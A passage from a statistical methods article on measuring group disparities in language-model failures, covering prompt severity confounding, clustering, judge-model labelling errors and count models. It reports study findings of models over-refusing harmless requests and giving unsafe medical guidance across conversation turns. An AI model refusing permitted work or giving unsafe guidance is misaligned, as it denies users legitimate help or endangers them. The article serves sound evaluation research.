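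where $b_i$ is 1 for prompts about group B and 0 for prompts about group A. Let $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$ be the average severities in the two populations of prompts. The random intercept $r_i$ has a mean of zero in each group, so it can only represent how far a prompt lies from its own group's average. The averages themselves end up in the fixed effects, $\mu_A=\bar s_A$ and $\mu_B=\bar s_B+\delta$. The group coefficient is therefore

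$$\mu_B-\mu_A=\delta+(\bar s_B-\bar s_A).$$

The data determine only the sum of the sensitivity and the severity difference. A sensitivity of 0.4 with equal severity fits the failure counts exactly as well as a sensitivity of zero with a severity difference of 0.4.

Even if the two populations of prompts are equally severe, one sample will be somewhat harsher than the other by chance. The random intercept widens the interval to allow for that. It can't remove a difference between the populations themselves, such as when prompt writers write harsher prompts about the groups they expect to find mistreated.

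Suppose a language model fails on 5% of mild prompts and 25% of severe prompts, whichever group they are about, so it has no sensitivity to group and $\delta=0$. A quarter of the prompts about group A are severe, compared with half of those about group B. The failure rates are then 0.10 and 0.15. Average severity differs by $0.25\times\log 5=0.40$, and $e^{0.40}$ is about 1.5, so the regression gives a rate ratio of about 1.5 even though $\delta=0$.

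With 200 prompts per group and ten repeats, the gap has a standard error of 0.014 when prompts are the clusters, and its 95% interval is 0.023 to 0.077. With 50 prompts per group, the gap would usually fall just short of significance. With 800, it would be about seven standard errors from zero, so collecting more prompts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Adding severity as a covariate solves the problem if the evaluator can measure severity accurately. The ratio is then 1 among mild prompts and 1 among severe ones. Imperfect measurement helps much less. If raters correctly label 80% of the mild prompts and 80% of the severe ones, the ratio is still 1.38 among prompts they label mild and 1.28 among those they label severe.

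Human raters may not reach even that accuracy, since what looks severe to a person may not be what triggers the model. NIST estimated how difficult the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were for 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to those estimates. A language model used as the rater may also react to the group, and its severity scores would then absorb part of $\delta$. Hiding the group's name before rating reduces that risk.

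The alternative is to match prompts, as in RefusalBench, which consists of 47 triples. The three prompts in each triple set the same task at three levels of biological risk. Matching matters because refusal rates depend heavily on the task. At the lowest risk level, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the time on one type of task and 100% of the time on another. Without matching, an uneven mix of tasks could have produced a large difference between risk levels by itself.

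Matching prompts controls only for the features they share. GSM-Symbolic used the same problem templates in both conditions, but the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues added a covariate for number size, based on the sum of the numbers' logarithms, which accounted for half of the changes that had remained significant in their reanalysis.

Whether to adjust for severity depends on which gap the evaluator wants to measure. If people's requests about group B are more severe, users asking about that group encounter 1.5 times as many failures. That ratio describes users' experience, but it doesn't show that the language model treats otherwise identical requests differently. Speech researchers make the same choice when they decide whether to adjust for what speakers say. The unadjusted ratio supports a claim about users' experience only if the sampled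 requests have the mix of severity that occurs in real use. If prompt authors chose the mix, the ratio supports neither claim.

For some requests, "otherwise identical" is hard to define. The same insult can do more harm to one group than to another because of how people have used it in the past. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count that extra harm as part of severity or as part of the group effect.

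### Clustering in RefusalBench

When a study compares the companies that provide models, the models take the place of speakers. This is why the interval around RefusalBench's odds ratio of 21 was much wider when Weidener and colleagues clustered responses by model instead of by prompt, with a standard error 3.6 times as large on the log scale. The regression covered 18 of the 19 models, four of them from Anthropic. A mixed-effects regression with random intercepts for AI models and prompts estimated a variance of 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts.

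Weidener and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of only 0.022 within prompts, and they conclude that they don't need a full mixed model. That correlation is less harmless than it looks. The 18 models answered each prompt five times, which gives 90 responses per prompt and a design effect of

$$1+(90-1)\times0.022=2.96.$$

Those 90 responses carry about as much information as 30 independent ones for estimating an average refusal rate on similar prompts. This loss of information doesn't affect the comparison of providers, because every model answered the same prompts, but that comparison is limited by the small number of models.

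In the comparison of risk levels, by contrast, the label belongs to the prompt. Refusal rates rose from 20.0% at the lowest level to 41.8% at the highest, and Weidener and colleagues report a p-value of $4.6\times10^{-84}$ from a Mann–Whitney test. With 47 prompts at each level, that test can't produce a p-value below about $10^{-27}$, so they must have counted responses as independent units. The increase is large and the prompts are matched, so it is probably real, but the p-value greatly overstates the evidence.

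Even the wider interval, from 5.70 to 77.55, may be too narrow. Two of Anthropic's four models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, differed on only 6 of 703 matched responses. In addition, 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues consider consistent with a policy filter that uses a few standard refusals. If one filter makes most of these decisions, the four models are closer to one independent unit than to four. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises against conventional cluster-robust standard errors when there are few clusters, and recommends bias-corrected versions or sensitivity analyses. That advice seems clearly to apply here, since only four of the 18 models are from Anthropic.

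The narrower interval, from clustering by prompt, is still useful for describing how much the gap between these 18 models might change with other prompts of the same kind. The wider interval also applies to other models that the same companies might release. Which one to use depends on whether we treat the models as a fixed list or as a sample. Psychologists have argued about the same choice for test items since the 1970s.

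### The dispute over fixed and random items

As Chang and Lane explain Clark's 1973 argument, an analysis that ignores variation between words has a false-alarm rate that approaches 100% as the number of participants grows. Extra repeats have the same effect when an analysis ignores variation between prompts. In the invented example, the false-alarm rate of the pooled analysis would rise from 38% with ten repeats per prompt to 77% with 100.

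Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the tests psychologists commonly used, which allowed for variation between participants or between words but not both. In extreme cases, the false-alarm rate was at least ten times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny later recommended mixed models with random effects for both.

The main reply came from Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen in 1999. In the abstract, reprinted in their *Corrigendum to "How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'"* (2006), they argue that the right analysis depends on details of the design, such as whether the researcher matched the items or rotated them across conditions. Many readers concluded that they need not analyse variation between items if the design is balanced.

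In *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), Raaijmakers calls that reading "absolutely untrue" in a passage that Chang and Lane quote. He argues that balancing fixes poor matching but doesn't show that a result holds for other items. He also discusses balanced designs in which only some items show the effect. In a crossed test, for example, 10 of 200 prompts might produce the entire gap. The matching would be perfect, but another 200 prompts from the same source could easily contain 5 or 15 such prompts, and the gap would shrink or grow by half.

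Treating items as fixed is easier to justify when a study uses every item that exists. If a study includes $n$ of the $N$ prompts in a population, the part of the variance that comes from choosing prompts shrinks by a factor of $1-n/N$. In the invented example, with 200 prompts per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.021 if the supply of prompts is unlimited, 0.016 if only 400 prompts exist for each group, and 0.007 if the 200 are all there are. Treating prompts as fixed therefore corresponds to $n/N = 1$, and treating them as random corresponds to $n/N$ near 0. Prompts are nearly always close to the random case, because anyone can rephrase a request. Models may be closer to the fixed case, because a company might offer only a handful and a test can include almost all of them.

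Baguley (2012), in the blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, accepts that some designs justify simpler tests but adds that conclusions from a restricted pool of items apply only to that pool. Matching prompts across groups creates the same limit. If an evaluator keeps only requests that make equal sense for every group, the result applies only to such requests and excludes the most group-specific ones.

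In its report AI 800-3, NIST describes a choice between measuring accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on similar questions (generalised accuracy). According to NIST's summary, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the $n$ question scores divided by $\sqrt n$, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Mixed models give narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

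In the invented example, the pooled standard error of 0.0095 is too large for the gap on these particular prompts, where it should be 0.007, and far too small for the gap on similar prompts, where it should be 0.021.

### Claims that a prompt set can support

An evaluator can limit the claim to the prompts in the test. The only uncertainty is then the randomness of the responses, so the smaller standard error is the right one. Baguley considers this enough in some cases, such as applied work on a particular set of items or a counterexample to a claim that something always happens. Similarly, a company can compare two versions of its model on a standing set of prompts, and one reproducible failure disproves the claim that a model never fails. But Wolsiefer warns, in a discussion of psychological tests of implicit attitudes, that treating items as fixed supports conclusions only about those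 exact items. The evaluator can report that the model failed more often on the 200 prompts about group B than on the 200 about group A, though whether the group caused the difference still depends on severity.

The evaluator can make a broader claim by assuming that prompts are exchangeable within categories and families. Topics get fixed effects because we know in advance that they differ. NIST found, for example, that chemistry questions were harder for language models than physics or biology questions. Families and individual prompts get random intercepts. The claim then covers other prompts that the same process would produce on the same topics. This claim is much more credible if the evaluator writes the process down and a second team follows it and gets similar failure rates. Lin also recommends defining the unit of analysis in advance, which prevents an evaluator from choosing whichever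 clustering makes a gap significant.

Clark suggested giving each participant a different random sample of words, which simplifies the analysis. The equivalent here is to use a new prompt for every response. In the invented example, the pooled standard error of 0.0095 would be correct if the 4,000 responses came from 4,000 independently drawn prompts. It would not be correct for 4,000 variations on 20 templates, because prompts that share a template are not independent draws.

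Sampling prompts from real use gives the strongest basis for treating them as random, because the population is then a known set of requests, with the severity and repetition that users produce. But logs rarely record the group, so someone has to infer it from the text. One person may send many of the requests, in which case users are clusters too. Failures can also be very rare. At the 0.34% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for harmless requests, 4,000 sampled requests would yield about 14 refusals across all groups.

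A random sample of requests doesn't isolate the model's sensitivity to a group, because requests about different groups also differ in severity. To estimate that sensitivity as well, the evaluator can add group wordings to the sampled requests and run each request under every condition. The requests are still a random sample, but the evaluator has to write the wordings and needs several for each group.

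## Checking that failures are labelled equally well for every group

Evaluators rarely label thousands of responses by hand. They usually count failures using a keyword rule that searches for typical phrases, a classifier trained to recognise refusals or harm, or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to label responses. All of these make mistakes. If they make more mistakes on one group's responses, the failure counts can differ between groups even when the true counts are the same.

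Refusals are relatively easy to label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human annotators. On responses where the annotators agreed with each other, a classifier called WildGuard gave the same label as they did 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. Both figures overstate accuracy because they leave out the responses that divided the annotators. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase rule with a panel of judge models on 150 prompts and found four disagreements, all cases where the rule had missed a hedged refusal.

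High overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on the failure label. The two-step classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* was about 92% accurate against each of two annotators, but most of the responses were refusals. On compliance, the failure in that study, it scored only 52% and 58%.

### A gap made of labelling errors

Suppose both groups truly fail 2% of the time. The judge catches 90% of failures in either group but wrongly flags 0.5% of the good responses in group A and 2.5% of those in group B. It is more than 97% accurate for both groups.

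Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of good responses it passes. The observed rate $p$ combines the failures it catches with the good responses it wrongly flags:

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

For group A this is $0.90\times0.02+0.005\times0.98=0.0229$, and for group B it is $0.0425$. The ratio is 1.86, although the true ratio is 1. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

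$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. It gives $0.0179/0.895=0.02$ for group A and $0.0175/0.875=0.02$ for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 |
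| Observed rate | 2.29% | 4.25% | 1.86 |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 0.89% | 3.11% | 3.48 |

The extra false flags raise group B's average, so neither a random intercept nor more prompts can remove the false gap, just as they can't when the groups differ in severity. A crossed design doesn't help either if the judge reacts to the wording that identifies the group.

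False flags distort the ratio most when failures are rare. If both groups failed 20% of the time, the same judge would produce a ratio of only 1.09. Errors that are equal across groups can also make a real gap look smaller. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of good responses in both groups and the true failure rates were 2% and 4%, the observed ratio would be 1.41 instead of 2.

The last line of the table shows why the correction needs separate error rates for each group. Using the average specificity, 0.985, subtracts too much from group A and too little from group B, which widens the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate under the judge's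 raw labels. After correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

Using separate error rates removed that confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, because no correction can do much with a judge this poor. The judge barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, so the denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ was only about 0.09, and dividing by it magnified every error.

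### Evidence that errors depend on the group

Toxicity classifiers have long made such errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study by Sap and colleagues (2019), in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

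Newer filters have similar problems, though not always in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter's rate of flagging harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English. Another flagged more of the harmful prompts in African American English, and a third flagged slightly fewer harmful dialect prompts. These filters screen prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges that label responses.

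Spelling may also affect the labels. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that judge models report more bias in text with typos and informal spelling. The paper acknowledges that these spellings might reveal bias the judges had overlooked, rather than cause false reports.

### A failed judge in RefusalBench

Labelling errors can vary with any condition that changes the responses. Weidener and colleagues encountered this when they checked whether the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request, had affected their RefusalBench results. They ran five models on 36 of their prompts under four alternative system prompts, with five responses per prompt. Two of their three original judges were unavailable, so they used replacements.

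DeepSeek R1's apparent refusal rate was 93.3% with no system prompt and 77.2% with one that told it to refuse when in doubt, so the instruction seemed to make it refuse less.

The cause was one of the replacement judges, Palmyra X5. It labelled 58.1% of the responses it judged across the five models "non-responsive", compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges, even though the affected responses contained long technical answers. The analysis counted non-responsive answers as refusals. When all three judges disagreed, it used the most restrictive label, "non-responsive", so a single faulty judge could turn a split vote into a refusal. Palmyra failed most often on the responses R1 wrote without a system prompt, which had the longest reasoning.

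Weidener and colleagues then stopped counting non-responsive labels as refusals. R1's refusal rates became 15.0% with no system prompt and 31.1% with the restrictive one, which reversed the direction of the effect.

The new rates depend on how the responses without a usable label are counted. Weidener and colleagues kept all 180 responses per condition in the denominator, which treats the unlabelled ones as answers rather than refusals. The published percentages imply about 141 unlabelled responses with no system prompt and 83 with the restrictive one. Dropping them would give refusal rates of 69% and 58%, and the difference would return to its original direction. The manual inspection supports treating them as answers, but relabelling them with a working judge would be better. Anyone comparing groups should report how many responses the judge couldn't label in each group.

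### Agreement between two judges

Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to label responses from 21 language models as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. For refusals of harmless prompts, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.847. On ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, the over-refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 8.61% according to one judge's labels and 8.71% according to the other's.

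For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. The same model's rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that gave partial or indirect help, or began with a safety warning. Under the first judge, the model's rates for the groups highlighted in the audit range from 0.04% to 0.20%, so a slight difference in how the judge treats those groups could explain the entire gap.

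One author also read 50 responses on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts total 88, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels each time and the author could agree with only one of them per response. The author may have checked only whether each response was safe, in which case a refusal and a safe answer would both count as correct. So the check doesn't show which judge is better at recognising harm.

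Two judges can agree closely and still make errors that depend on the group, because both may make the same ones. Shared errors also make adding judges less useful than it would be if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of panels of similar judges on one benchmark. Its predictions were typically off by 0.078 when they assumed independent errors and by 0.008 when they allowed for correlated ones.

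Collecting more responses doesn't solve the problem either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses to a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to the wording of the judge's instructions. The 43.8% is rough because there were only three judges. It also reflects differences in how strict judges are overall, whereas a comparison of groups depends on whether judges are stricter with one group than another.

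### Judge effects in the regression

A regression can estimate that difference in strictness along with the gap itself. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this approach to compare language models. People and automated graders score the same responses, and the regression includes effects for the grader, the language model and the combination of the two. The last of these shows whether a grader favours a particular model, such as one from its own family.

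For our purposes, groups take the place of language models:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{failure label})=\beta_0+\beta_1a+\beta_2b+\beta_3ab+r_i.$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a label from the judge and 0 for one from a person, and $b$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the gap between the groups in people's labels, and $\beta_3$ is how much larger that gap is in the judge's labels. In the invented example, leaving aside the prompt intercepts $r_i$, $\beta_2$ is 0 and $\beta_3$ is 0.64. Because a person and the judge label the same response, the model also needs a random intercept for each response.

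When there are several graders, Dubois and colleagues treat each person as a draw from one distribution and each automated grader as a draw from another. This helps when some graders have labelled only a few responses. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach works for scores, pass-or-fail labels and counts.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to fit the model but not how biased real judges are. The coefficient $\beta_3$ combines false flags with missed failures, which need different fixes. Because the model allows the judge to differ from people by any amount in each group, the estimate of $\beta_2$ depends mainly on the responses people have labelled.

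### Hand-labelling and correcting

Correcting the rates requires hand labels from every group. A simple random sample is inefficient when failures are rare. With 200 good responses from group B, the standard error of the false-flag rate would be 1.1 percentage points, more than half the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues give a condition under which a corrected judge is more precise than hand labels alone, and Group B doesn't meet it. Even with unlimited judge labels, correcting them with error rates from a random sample would give 1.7 times the variance of averaging the hand labels in that sample.

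It is better to sample flagged and passed responses separately within each group, and to hide the judge's verdict from the labellers. If each group has 2,000 responses, the judge in the example flags about 46 in group A and 85 in group B. Checking all 131 would reveal 36 real failures in each group, so the false gap would disappear.

Missed failures are harder to find. Each group has about four among the more than 1,900 responses that the judge passed, so a sample of 300 would contain none more than half the time. Even if the sample contained none, up to 1% of the passed responses could still be failures, and at 1% the judge would be catching only about 65% of failures.

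Because this design samples flagged responses more heavily, the raw shares in the hand-labelled sample are not the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Let $u$ be the share of flagged responses that are real failures and $v$ the share of passed responses that are. For each group,

$$q_1=\frac{pu}{pu+(1-p)v},\qquad 1-q_0=\frac{p(1-u)}{p(1-u)+(1-p)(1-v)}.$$

Putting these into the correction gives $\theta=pu+(1-p)v$, the failures among flagged responses plus the failures among passed ones. The error rates are still worth reporting because they show what kind of mistake the judge makes and for which groups.

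The interval has to include uncertainty from both the prompts and the hand labels. Lee and colleagues' formula covers the test responses and the hand labels, but it treats responses as independent, so its interval would be too narrow for repeats of the same prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated peer review, handles clustering with a bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 rounds resamples whole papers, redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applies the correction.

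To compare groups, the evaluator can resample prompts instead of papers, redraw $u$ and $v$ separately for each group, and calculate the rate ratio each time. In a crossed design, the evaluator should include the responses from every group condition for each resampled prompt. If the hand-labelled sample contains no missed failures, every redraw of the miss rate will be zero, so the interval will not account for missed failures. Lee and colleagues avoid a similar problem by adding one success and one failure to each error count.

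The mixed model can also include the judge's errors directly. If responses to prompt $i$ truly fail with probability $p_i$, the judge flags them with probability $(1-q_0)+(q_0+q_1-1)p_i$, where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the values for that prompt's group. A Bayesian version can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from the hand labels while fitting the rest of the model, so their uncertainty carries through to the group coefficient.

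These checks assume the hand labels are correct, but people's errors can also depend on the group. If people wrongly flagged 1% of good responses in only one group, a true failure rate of 2% in that group would look like about 3%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes a later study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

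Hiding the group from annotators does not always make them label failures equally well for every group. In the 2019 study, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. For dialect comparisons, at least some of the annotators should speak the dialect.

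## Choosing a distribution for the counts

Once every response has a label, each prompt has a failure count out of $K$ repeats. The count can't exceed $K$, so the binomial is the natural model, and speech researchers' reason for preferring the Poisson doesn't apply.

For a prompt with failure probability $p$, the Poisson variance is larger than the binomial variance by a factor of

$$\frac{Kp}{Kp(1-p)}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

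| Failure rate | Poisson variance ÷ binomial variance | Ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The Poisson works well for harmful output that occurs 2% of the time, but refusals are often too common for it. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered only 69% of the JBB benchmark prompts that a model should answer, so it refused about 31%. The right distribution can also differ between models in the same study. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reports unsafe rates from 0.8% for the safest models to 36.8% for the worst. The Poisson variance is about 1% too large at the first rate and 58% at the second.

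The Poisson distribution also assigns substantial probability to impossible counts when rates are high. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the Poisson gives a 29% chance of more than ten refusals in ten repeats.

A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that the Poisson fits, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. In the invented example, the average failure rate is 0.10, but all the failures come from touchy prompts that fail half the time. The average variance of a count within a prompt is 0.5, but it would be 1.0 under a Poisson distribution.

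Using a Poisson model where a binomial one is correct matters more in a crossed design than in a nested one. The failure counts have a total variance of 4.5 in each group. A Poisson model attributes 1.0 of it to the repeats and 3.5 to differences between prompts, while a binomial model attributes 0.5 to the repeats and 4.0 to the prompts. In a nested design, the standard error of the gap depends on the total, so the Poisson model's two errors largely cancel. In a crossed design, the differences between prompts drop out of the comparison, leaving the variance from the repeats. If the gap is the same for every prompt, the Poisson interval for the rate ratio is then about 1.4 times as wide as it should be, and the evaluator may miss a real gap.

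### Violations per conversation or document

The Poisson distribution is a good starting point when one unit can contain any number of failures. A long document might include six defamatory claims, and one conversation turn might include three. The offset is then the log of the number of words or turns.

If a judge labels each turn safe or unsafe, the number of unsafe turns can't exceed the number of turns, and the turns are the binomial trials. Another option is to model only whether a conversation contained any failure. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of how people learn from chatbots, uses a Poisson model for the number of "constructive" turns a user takes in a conversation and a logistic regression for whether there is at least one. The two models can lead to different conclusions about safety as well, because one group might have a few conversations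 with many failures and another might have many conversations with one failure each.

An offset assumes that the expected count is proportional to exposure. For speech, Liu and colleagues state this as the expected number of errors doubling when the number of words doubles. Conversations can badly violate this assumption because the failure rate can change from turn to turn. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 fixed three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious illness asks for help treating it without a doctor. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses.

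Suppose a model behaves this way towards two groups, but users in group A stop after one turn and users in group B continue for three. The failure rate per turn is 0.264 for group A and 0.475, the average of the three rates, for group B. A regression with turns as the offset would give a rate ratio of 1.8, although the model treats the groups identically at every turn. The coefficient on the log of the number of turns would have to be about 1.5 instead of 1 to fit these figures.

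The error can also go the other way. In the cancer study, 5.2% of multi-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 14.7% of single-turn ones, whereas an offset would have predicted more failures in the longer conversations. The two sets of conversations may have differed in more than their length.

Turns in the same conversation aren't independent either. If they were, the rates that Jamil and Schmitt found would produce at least one unsafe response in 87% of conversations, but the actual figure was 71.6%. Some of this clustering comes from differences between the eight models. A random intercept for each conversation can account for the rest.

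Measuring failures per word causes a similar problem. If a response tends to contain one harmful instruction regardless of its length, a 400-word response has half the failure rate of a 200-word response. A group that receives longer responses would look safer.

### When a refusal ends the conversation

Some conversations are short because of the failure under study. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request with probability $h$ on each turn, and users leave after a refusal or after $T$ turns. The expected numbers of refusals and turns per conversation are

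$$E(\text{refusals})=1-(1-h)^T,\qquad E(\text{turns})=\frac{1-(1-h)^T}{h}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $h$, so dividing total refusals by total turns still gives the correct rate. With $T=10$, let $h$ be 0.1 for group A and 0.2 for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a refusal | 65% | 89% | 1.37 |
| Average number of turns | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.69 |
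| Total refusals ÷ total turns | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Average of each conversation's own rate | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.68 |

Without an offset, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.37. Averaging the per-conversation rates also fails, because a conversation that ends in a refusal on the first turn has a rate of 1 and gets as much weight as a ten-turn conversation.

The offset works here only because $h$ is constant. If the model refuses mostly on the first turn, users who continue past it add turns with few refusals, which lowers their group's rate. Conversations also drop out selectively, and those that reach turn eight are mostly about subjects the model rarely refuses, so the observed refusal rate falls from turn to turn even if it is constant within each conversation.

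A safer choice is a binomial model with one row for each turn that took place and the turn number as a covariate. The evaluator can then compare the groups at the same point in the conversation. If the failure is harmful output and refusals end conversations, this also prevents a group that the AI model refuses early from looking safer just because it never reaches the riskier turns.

In some datasets, session length and outcome cannot be separated. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that in its version of the CoSafe data, all 750 risky sessions had three turns and all 1,050 others had one, so the number of turns alone classified every session correctly. The paper recommends reporting how well length alone predicts the label, and the same check should be run before using an offset.

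### Six models and their variances

In the table below, $\mu=Kp$ is the expected count. The dispersion parameter $\phi$ means something different in each model that uses it. The negative binomial and beta-binomial formulas follow the documentation of glmmTMB, an R package for mixed models.

| Model | Variance of a count | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, logit link | $Kp(1-p)$ | Odds ratio |
| Binomial, log link | $Kp(1-p)$ | Rate ratio |
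| Poisson with robust standard errors | $\mu$ assumed, then replaced by an estimate from the data | Rate ratio |
| Negative binomial, log link | $\mu+\mu^2/\phi$ or $\mu(1+\phi)$ | Rate ratio |
| Beta-binomial, logit link | $Kp(1-p)\,\dfrac{\phi+K}{\phi+1}$ | Odds ratio |
| Observation-level random effect | Poisson: $\mu+\mu^2(e^{\sigma^2}-1)$; binomial: no simple formula | Rate ratio with log link, odds ratio with logit link |

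The choice between a rate ratio and an odds ratio matters when failures are common. Zou (2004), in *A Modified Poisson Regression Approach to Prospective Studies with Binary Data*, reanalysed a trial of a blood substitute for trauma patients. Adjusted for injury severity, the risk of death with the treatment was 2.30 times the risk with saline, but the odds ratio was 6.82. Among the most severely injured, 12 of 13 treated patients died, compared with 6 of 10 given saline, which gives a risk ratio of 1.54 and an odds ratio of 8.

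The odds ratio also differs from the ratio of rates for refusals. RefusalBench reports an odds ratio of 21 for Anthropic's models compared with the others. If the other models refused 20% of the time, this would correspond to a refusal rate of 84% for Anthropic's models, which is 4.2 times as high rather than 21 times.

Unlike an odds ratio, a rate ratio has the drawback that its size depends on which outcome we count. If a model refuses 90% of one group's requests and 95% of another's, the ratio of refusal rates is 1.06, but the ratio of compliance rates is 2. The odds ratio is 2.1 for refusals, and counting compliance instead only inverts it to 1/2.1. This is another reason to decide in advance which outcome is the failure.

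A log link allows predicted probabilities above 1, and random intercepts make this worse. If a typical prompt fails 30% of the time and the intercepts have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the model implies a failure probability above 1 for 11% of prompts. If the typical rate is 2%, this happens for about one prompt in 20,000. Binomial models with a log link are also hard to fit. On another medical dataset, Zou had to try several starting values before his software found a solution.

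Zou's alternative is to fit an ordinary Poisson regression to binary outcomes and correct the standard errors afterwards. Suppose $a$ of $n_1$ responses in one group are failures and $c$ of $n_0$ in the other. The Poisson variance of the log rate ratio and the robust variance are

$$\frac1a+\frac1c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1a-\frac1{n_1}+\frac1c-\frac1{n_0}.$$

Since $\frac1a-\frac1{n_1}=\frac1a\left(1-\frac{a}{n_1}\right)$, the correction multiplies each group's term by one minus its failure rate, which removes exactly the excess factor of $1/(1-p)$. In simulations with 100 to 500 subjects, Zou found that the 95% intervals contained the true value 98.1% to 99.3% of the time without the correction and 94.4% to 96.5% of the time with it.

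Those simulations used independent observations. With several responses per prompt, the robust calculation has to treat each prompt as a cluster, and the correction can then increase the standard error instead of reducing it. In the invented example, each group has 200 failures, so a Poisson regression on the pooled responses gives the log rate ratio a standard error of 0.10. The Poisson assumption makes the variance too large by a factor of 1.11, but ignoring the clusters makes it too small by a factor of 5, so the correct standard error is 0.21.

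### Extra variation in the counts

The beta-binomial assumes that failure probabilities vary between counts according to a beta distribution. If we write $\rho=1/(\phi+1)$, its variance becomes

$$Kp(1-p)\,[1+(K-1)\rho],$$

which is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. With the invented example's figures, this is $0.9\times5=4.5$, the total variance found earlier.

An observation-level random effect gives each row of data its own intercept. When the data have one row per prompt, this effect is identical to a random intercept for prompts, so a model with both has two terms for the same variation. Combining a prompt intercept with a beta-binomial creates the same overlap. In a crossed design, each prompt has a row for every group condition, so the prompt intercept and the observation-level effect are distinct. The prompt intercept represents what a prompt's rows have in common,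 and the observation-level effect represents how they differ beyond the overall group gap.

Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, tested both approaches on simulated counts of eggs hatched from a clutch, which have the same structure as failures among repeats. The observation-level model worked well when the extra variation was normal noise on the logit scale, but it gave biased estimates when the data came from a beta-binomial. The beta-binomial model did reasonably well on both kinds of data, though it tended to underestimate effects when the noise was normal. Harrison recommends fitting both and distrusting the observation-level model if they disagree.

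There is less evidence for the beta-binomial, because Harrison fitted it to one dataset per scenario and fitted the model with an observation-level random effect to 1,000. In *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data*, Harrison (2014) found that this random effect doesn't fix the bias in Poisson models when the data contain too many zeros, as they would if some prompts never caused a failure.

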